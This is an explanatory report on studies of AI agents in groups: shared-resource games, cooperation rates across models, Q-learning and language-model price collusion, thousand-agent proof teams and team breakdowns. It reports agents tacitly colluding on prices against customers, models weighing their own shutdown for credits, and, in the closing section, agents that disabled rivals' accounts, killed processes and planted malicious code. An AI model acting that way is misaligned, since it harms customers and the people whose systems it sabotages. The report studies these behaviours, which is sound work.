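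The planner optimizes for the whole group, so agents that fall short of its result might be selfish. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also calculated what four self-interested households would do. Like the planner, these households keep the reserve half full with a discount factor of 0.95, but they run it down in the harsher versions if the factor is only 0.90. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the agents' failure, but impatience, poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could.

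When the researchers set the models to reason for longer, Gemini's average shortfall in the harshest version dropped from 46 to 10 per cent, but the other two models showed no clear change. Longer reasoning can therefore prevent some of these failures, but not reliably.

### Groups of up to 256 agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided the expense of running hundreds of language models at once by having three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, write strategies and turn them into programs. The prompt asked for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. The programs then played in groups of up to 256 for 20 rounds, with access only to the number of members who had cooperated in the previous round.

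For each game, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest totals a group could earn, then scored the group's actual total by where it fell between the two. In the public goods game, a group earns the most when everyone contributes in every round. In a second game, the group avoids a disaster if half its members contribute, so it earns the most when exactly half do. In a third game, members share a resource, and the group earns the most when everyone holds back until the last round and then takes as much as possible.

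The researchers also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows how well these users' agents did in the end, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible total) to 100 (the highest).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish agents. Small groups did better partly because some, by chance, contained only cooperative agents, whose high earnings attracted imitators. The payoffs also favoured small groups, since a contributor in the public goods game got back half of what it gave in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Olson expected large groups to fail for this reason, and more capable agents would face the same payoffs.

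These agents couldn't talk to each other, identify free-riders or punish them, and their selfishness came from the prompt. The results therefore show what might happen if users kept choosing selfish agents because they earned more, not what goals AI systems would adopt on their own.

### Stronger models that cooperate more

In some tests, however, larger models cooperated more than smaller ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and its four larger models about 70 per cent. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern, with rates of 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 48 per cent for GPT-5.4.

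Newer models weren't consistently more cooperative than older ones. The cooperation rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Over a similar period, the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent. Affonso found that the identity of a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

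A high rate of cooperation also isn't always a sign of skill. In games with a known last round, a self-interested player should defect in that round, when nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, so Gemini could have exploited it.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Teams of five copies of the same model played in two simulated worlds. In one, apples grew only if somebody spent time cleaning a river. In the other, picked apples grew back only if others remained nearby, so a team could permanently strip an orchard. The agents had to discover hidden rules, such as which tools cleaned which kind of waste. They played five trials of up to 400 steps in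 each world and could carry notes from one trial to the next, but they couldn't talk to each other.

Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both worlds, divided its earnings among the most evenly and shared the cleaning most widely. It also kept its orchards alive much longer than the other models, but every team of every model eventually stripped its orchard. Cooperation sometimes got worse with experience. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents wrote in their notes that saving apples wasn't worthwhile because others would eat them. In the river world, most teams left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents.

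Guo and colleagues then formed teams of five different models. In the river world, Claude kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team gathered more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In the orchard world, Claude stopped limiting how much it picked, and the team stripped the trees as fast as teams of weaker models had.

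The payoffs help explain why Claude's efforts worked in only one of the worlds. The researchers measured these payoffs using GPT-6 Luna agents, some told to care about the group and others only about themselves. A selfish agent earned the most when the four others cleaned the river, but a lone cleaner still earned more than agents in a team where nobody cleaned. This resembles Chicken, in which a player does better by giving way if nobody else will. In the orchard, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones whatever the others did, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One cooperative agent could keep the river clean, but it couldn't protect the orchard from four selfish agents.

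This is the best evidence that a stronger recent model cooperates better, but each team played only three versions of each world. The test also doesn't separate willingness to cooperate from skill, because a model that finds the right tools sooner will earn more however willing it is to share the work. Anthropic's models did best in both studies, so the results may reflect Anthropic's training as much as capability.

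### How much depends on the partner and the prompt

Copies of a model can look cooperative because they all follow the same fixed rule. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games to test whether five models responded to the situation. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool held less than 120 units at the end, there was a known probability *p* that the players would lose everything they had kept.

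If each player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each is certain to keep the remaining 20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of 40 × (1 − *p*). The group therefore does best by paying nothing when the risk, *p*, is below 50 per cent and by paying exactly 120 units in total when it is higher.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also paid when the risk was zero, although their payments then achieved nothing. When a neutrally worded prompt also stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's fell from 20 to 1.4, while Grok's barely changed.

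Tests with copies of one model also did not show how fragile some groups were. Six Gemini agents always reached the target. When the researchers replaced one with a Qwen agent, which usually skipped its last payment, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents had paid exactly what was needed, which left no margin to cover a missed payment.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling a model how closely a partner's decisions resemble its own can lead it to cooperate. The effect varied greatly between models.

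Results for a single family of models can differ just as much from one game to another. Qwen agents contributed nothing in the basic group game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) but cooperated in every round in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026). The two papers may have used different versions of Qwen, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a model by one game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, people cooperated twice as often with a fixed partner as with changing ones, while most models cooperated about as much or more when partners changed. The prospect of meeting again, which strongly supports cooperation in theory, seems to have had little effect on most models.

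Prompts also supplied most of the goals in these experiments. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to find out what models value when they are free to choose. They told GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 that each had to earn credits to keep running, then offered choices that affected both the model and a partner. Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to a partner described as its "continuation", but almost never did so when an otherwise identical description called the partner a "fork".

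Claude Fable 5.1 generally valued a partner's credits as highly as its own. When the prompt said that the test would run many times and be scored on the average number of credits, Fable favoured copies of itself. These were single choices about an imaginary partner, and Perrault and Wilder warned that changes in wording can dramatically alter the models' behaviour.

Theories about rival AI systems usually assume that each system keeps its goals even when someone rewrites its instructions. Today's models often don't, so their results in these games are weak evidence of how systems with stable goals would behave. Perrault and Wilder expect developers to give future agents more stable dispositions, because an agent that works alone for long periods is less useful if its attitude to others changes with every prompt.

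## AI agents that do act together

Groups of AI agents often waste shared resources, but in other tests they keep prices above the competitive level or prove theorems in teams of a thousand. The pricing agents each work for a different firm and could gain by undercutting the others, while the theorem-proving agents all work for the same principal, meaning the person or organisation whose goals they serve. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a swarm with one owner and interacting agents with different owners.

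### How simple algorithms learned to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pairs of simple programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method from 1989. They had no prior information about the market, no way to communicate and no instructions to collude.

Each program kept a table. The rows stood for the two prices that the firms had charged in the last period, and the columns for the prices it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell held an estimate of all future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. In every period the program took four steps:

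1. It found the row for the last period's prices.
2. It chose either the price with the highest estimate or a random one. Almost every choice was random at first, but only about 2 per cent were after a million periods.
3. It observed its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updated the cell it had just used.

Suppose the cell held an estimate of 5, the program earned 0.30, and the best estimate in the new row was 6. The program calculates a new value of 0.30 + 0.95 × 6 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.15, it raises the estimate to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15. The program can learn about retaliation this way because a price cut that raises profit today may lead to a row where the rival charges less.

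Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 per cent means full competition, and 100 per cent means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. In this market, each firm earns a profit of about 0.22 per period at the competitive price of about 1.47, and about 0.34 at the monopoly price of about 1.93. The programs' average gain was 85 per cent, or a profit of about 0.32 each per period.

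High prices don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program might not have learned that cutting its price would raise its profit. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54. The price war usually faded within five to seven periods, and in more than 95 per cent of cases the original cut was unprofitable. Programs with no memory, which couldn't retaliate, stayed close to competitive prices. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits, whose profit gain was only 16 per cent at a discount factor of 0.35. The programs that retaliated had learned, by trial and error, the kind of strategy that the theory of repeated games describes.

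At typical settings, the agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years if they set one price a day, or 19 months if they set one a minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, but few firms would pay for so much random experimentation.

### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need such a training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself notes. The prompt told it to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion, retaliation or who the competitor was.

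The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few words in the prompt. Over 21 runs of each version, agents whose prompt repeated that they should protect profits set much higher prices than agents whose prompt said that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. The first group's profits were close to a monopolist's. A company could therefore raise the risk of collusion with an instruction that looks harmless.

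Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. When they rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged substantially more. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which shrank over several periods. But avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one. Some pairs charged more than the monopoly price, which costs both firms money and looks more like a mistake than skilful collusion.

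Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the main result held. They also cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and started more price wars. Greater skill seems to help competitors cooperate in this setting, although it didn't reliably do so in the shared-resource games.

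Language models can also collude over what to sell. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between them, as many of Finland's legal cartels did.

### How sturdy the collusion is

Adding firms weakens collusion. The table shows Calvano and colleagues' results beside those of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which tested language models instructed to be patient. The columns use different measures, so only the trends are comparable.

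| Firms | Profit gain of Q-learning programs | How far language models' prices exceeded the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | – |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | – | 3% |

People show a similar pattern. In early laboratory experiments, pairs of sellers often colluded without talking, groups of three rarely did, and groups of four almost never did. The cartels that prosecutors caught had seven members on average, but those members could meet and talk.

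Talking also helps AI agents coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game with three to eight sellers. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the research, reports that agents with a private channel began discussing how to avoid a price war almost immediately and agreed on a minimum price before the third round. Agents without a private channel still matched each other's prices to the cent by watching a public board. Matching prices are weaker evidence of coordination than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up charging the same price.

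Mixing different kinds of agents can break up collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language models failed to sustain high prices against Q-learning programs, which couldn't interpret their signals. But Fish and colleagues found high prices in tests that also mixed different agents, so the effect must depend on the mixture.

Replacing an agent can also end an arrangement. A pilot test in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran five markets with two GPT-6 Luna agents each. The monopoly price was 1.93, and the researchers counted a market as collusive after two periods in which both agents set prices between about 1.70 and 2.32. Three markets qualified within 23 periods, and prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly price. The researchers then continued each collusive market for ten more periods in three ways.

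| Change | Periods in which both firms stayed in the collusive range |
|---|---|
| Both firms kept | 30 of 30 |
| One firm replaced by a fresh agent | 9 of 30 |
| Both firms replaced | 1 of 30 |

The newcomers ended the collusion by charging too much. They began near the highest price in their instructions, so customers were no better off. This coordination failure hurt outsiders as well as the firms. The test covered only three markets, which is too few to show how often a newcomer would have this effect.

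These agents may miss the competitive price for reasons other than collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, and found that markets of language models were further from the competitive outcome than markets of people. Researchers who find high prices therefore need a further test, such as Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut, before they can call those prices collusive.

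Prompts can also affect whether agents collude. Tangermann reported in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude formed a price cartel while running vending machines in a simulation. An instruction to maximise profits gives an agent a reason to collude that it might not otherwise have.

### Petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied profit margins at German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from 2017. In markets with two stations, margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) rose by 28 per cent, according to OwnYourAI. A station that used to make 8 cents a litre would make about 2 cents more.

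The pattern of increases is more consistent with weaker competition than with better estimates of demand. Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor, though better estimates should have helped them too. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

This still doesn't prove that the programs colluded. Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations changed their prices. They also couldn't inspect the programs. Two stations might have bought software from the same supplier, or the software might have matched price cuts so quickly that neither station gained by making them. Either would raise prices without the programs learning to punish each other, as those in Calvano and colleagues' study did. Only learned punishment would show that independent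 agents had found a way to cooperate.

A newer study by Adams and colleagues, which Fish and colleagues cite, found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The cause could be collusion, better pricing or the kind of firm that adopts such tools. The German data predate language-model agents, and companies such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic have only recently adopted generative AI for pricing, so most of the evidence on how language models collude still comes from simulations.

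### What price collusion shows about rivals

Price collusion resembles the problem of powerful agents with different goals more closely than teamwork does. Each agent earns its own profit and could take sales from its rivals by charging less, and no court enforces the high price. The agents are also acting together against outsiders, the customers who pay that price.

But most of the obstacles described in the theory are absent from this setting. Each agent repeatedly chooses one number and immediately sees what the others chose. The firms are usually identical, so charging the same price gives them equal profits and leaves them nothing to negotiate. None of them can drive another out of business, and none is about to become much stronger. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm much lower costs than the other, the profit gain fell from 85 to 71 per cent. Even then, the programs only had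 to find a pair of prices, whereas allies or ruling factions must also agree on who will command an army or control a treasury.

### Large teams with one goal

The largest AI teams work on mathematics, where a computer can check every step of the result. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 Anthropic agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

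| Project in 2026 | Agents | Duration | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first proof (Anthropic, September) | Dozens | 11 days | A researcher gave direction |
| Fermat, second proof (Anthropic, November) | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | None during the run |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom, October) | Dozens | 24 days | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | 10,000 | 88 hours | Disputed |

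Axiom's agents had a lot of human help. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors and shows the detailed blueprint the agents received at the start.

The second Fermat team had less help than the first. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach and 47 smaller results from the first project. It also appointed one agent as leader and told the other 999 to expect work from it. The agents organised the rest themselves, using a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They used a third as much text as the first team and wrote a proof one seventh as long, though the material from the first project must have saved them some work.

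Shared records seem to have made much of the difference between failure and success. In the first Fermat project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped working together effectively. The team succeeded after it moved to a platform that kept a map of every statement and showed which ones were ready to prove. Computing limits were also a problem. Zhang and colleagues had to stop or restart more than half their runs with 100 agents on one machine because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. They then gave each agent its own machine.

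These projects show that coordinating a thousand agents is feasible, at least when the work divides into parts that a computer can check. They provide little evidence about whether rivals would cooperate, because no agent gained by letting another's proof fail and none had to worry about how the team would divide the reward. The principal also chose the goal, appointed the leader and supplied the records. In the terms used for human groups, the team had neither a collective action problem nor a commitment problem. If systems with different goals could agree on a common one, however, the size of the group might not be much of an obstacle.

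### Where teams break down

Teams of AI agents with a single goal still fail when their members must keep adjusting to one another. Anthropic found that agents work well when they treat each other as tools, with clear requests and replies, but have trouble when they treat each other as long-term peers.

Searching for software bugs suits a team because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. According to 冷眸, a team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 bugs, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as much output. Much of the difference came from the team searching more code. Within the same code, both methods needed about the same output per bug. Only 12 bugs turned up in both searches, so cooperation changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they searched.

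Building a computer game together was harder because a change by one agent could break another's code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files and then abandoned the conflicting work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code widely and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning fixed roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference to the results.

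Teams can also fail to combine what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents a choice in which the facts they all had pointed to the wrong answer, while facts that only one of them had pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

| Model | Groups that chose the right answer |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | About 17–18% |
| Sonnet 5 | About 36% |
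| Mythos 5 | About 85% |

A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups went wrong by failing to share or weigh the evidence. Groups of better models failed this way much less often, which suggests that the cause is a lack of skill. The temptation to free-ride, by contrast, may remain however skilled the agents are.

Similarity between agents causes other failures. In one project, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a test where agents competed to submit jobs to a queue, they all sent requests constantly. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Thinking alike may help sellers settle on one price without talking, but it causes problems when agents need to take turns or do different things.

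### Teams with incompatible instructions

One of Anthropic's tests falls between teamwork and rivalry. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, the agents assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them when their work kept disappearing. They disabled one another's accounts, shut down competing processes and planted malicious code.

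Newer models were much better at making peace. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while many runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. The newer models sometimes worked out that the other agents were only following different instructions. They then removed their malicious code, explained their goals and asked a human to decide.

This is some of the best evidence that more capable agents can settle a conflict over goals, but these agents gave up little by agreeing to a truce. They had no stake in the programming language beyond their instructions, and they could turn to a human with authority over all of them. Great powers and ruling factions usually have no such authority above them. Greater skill also made the agents more dangerous before a truce, since models at Mythos's level sometimes locked their rivals out before they considered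 negotiating. A permanent lockout would leave the victim no chance to retaliate or bargain.
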